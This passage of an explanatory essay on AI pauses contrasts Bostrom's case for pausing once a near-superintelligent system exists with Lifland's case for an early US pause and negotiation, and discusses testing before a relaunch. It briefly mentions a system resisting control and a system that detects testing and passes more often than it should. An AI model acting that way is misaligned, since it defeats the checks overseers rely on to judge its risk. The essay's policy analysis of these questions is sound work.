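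The moratorium still had benefits. The three countries released almost no new fallout for nearly three years, and their scientists' work during that time on detecting secret tests helped prepare the 1963 treaty.

### Pausing early or late

Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful once someone has a system ready to become superintelligent but hasn't yet fully deployed it. He therefore advises moving quickly to reach that point and slowly after it. Researchers could use the pause to examine the actual system instead of guessing about it. He expects safety work during the pause to progress very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and much more slowly after that.

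A pause could reduce the risk much more if it began after the system exists. Suppose the risk halves every ten years while researchers have only weaker models to study, but every six months once they can study the system itself. A one-year pause before the system exists would cut a 20 percent risk to about 18.7 percent, while a one-year pause afterwards would cut it to 5 percent. In both cases, 0.75 percent of people would die during the pause.

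That calculation assumes the builder can keep the system under control while studying it. But a company might use it for research from the first day, a spy might steal its weights, or the system might resist. Competition would also be fiercest just when the company was supposed to stop. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less advanced.

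Bostrom's argument applies better to safety research, because researchers learn most from the real system. Lifland's applies better to diplomacy, because a treaty, secure data centres and a register of chips take years to set up and have to be ready before that system exists. The best moment for a long pause is probably just before AI can do all of its own research, because models would already be useful to study and people could still follow how they were improving.

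Whoever pauses also needs a way to decide when to start again. In one of Bostrom's models, developers test the system repeatedly and launch it once the results are good enough. Each test fails with a probability equal to the true risk, so a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five, and one with a 10 percent chance passes nine times out of ten. Such tests can expose a terrible system but can hardly distinguish between those two, and a system that recognises it is being tested could pass more often than it should. Before testing, a developer would be wise to publish which results would stop a launch, because it is easier to be strict then.
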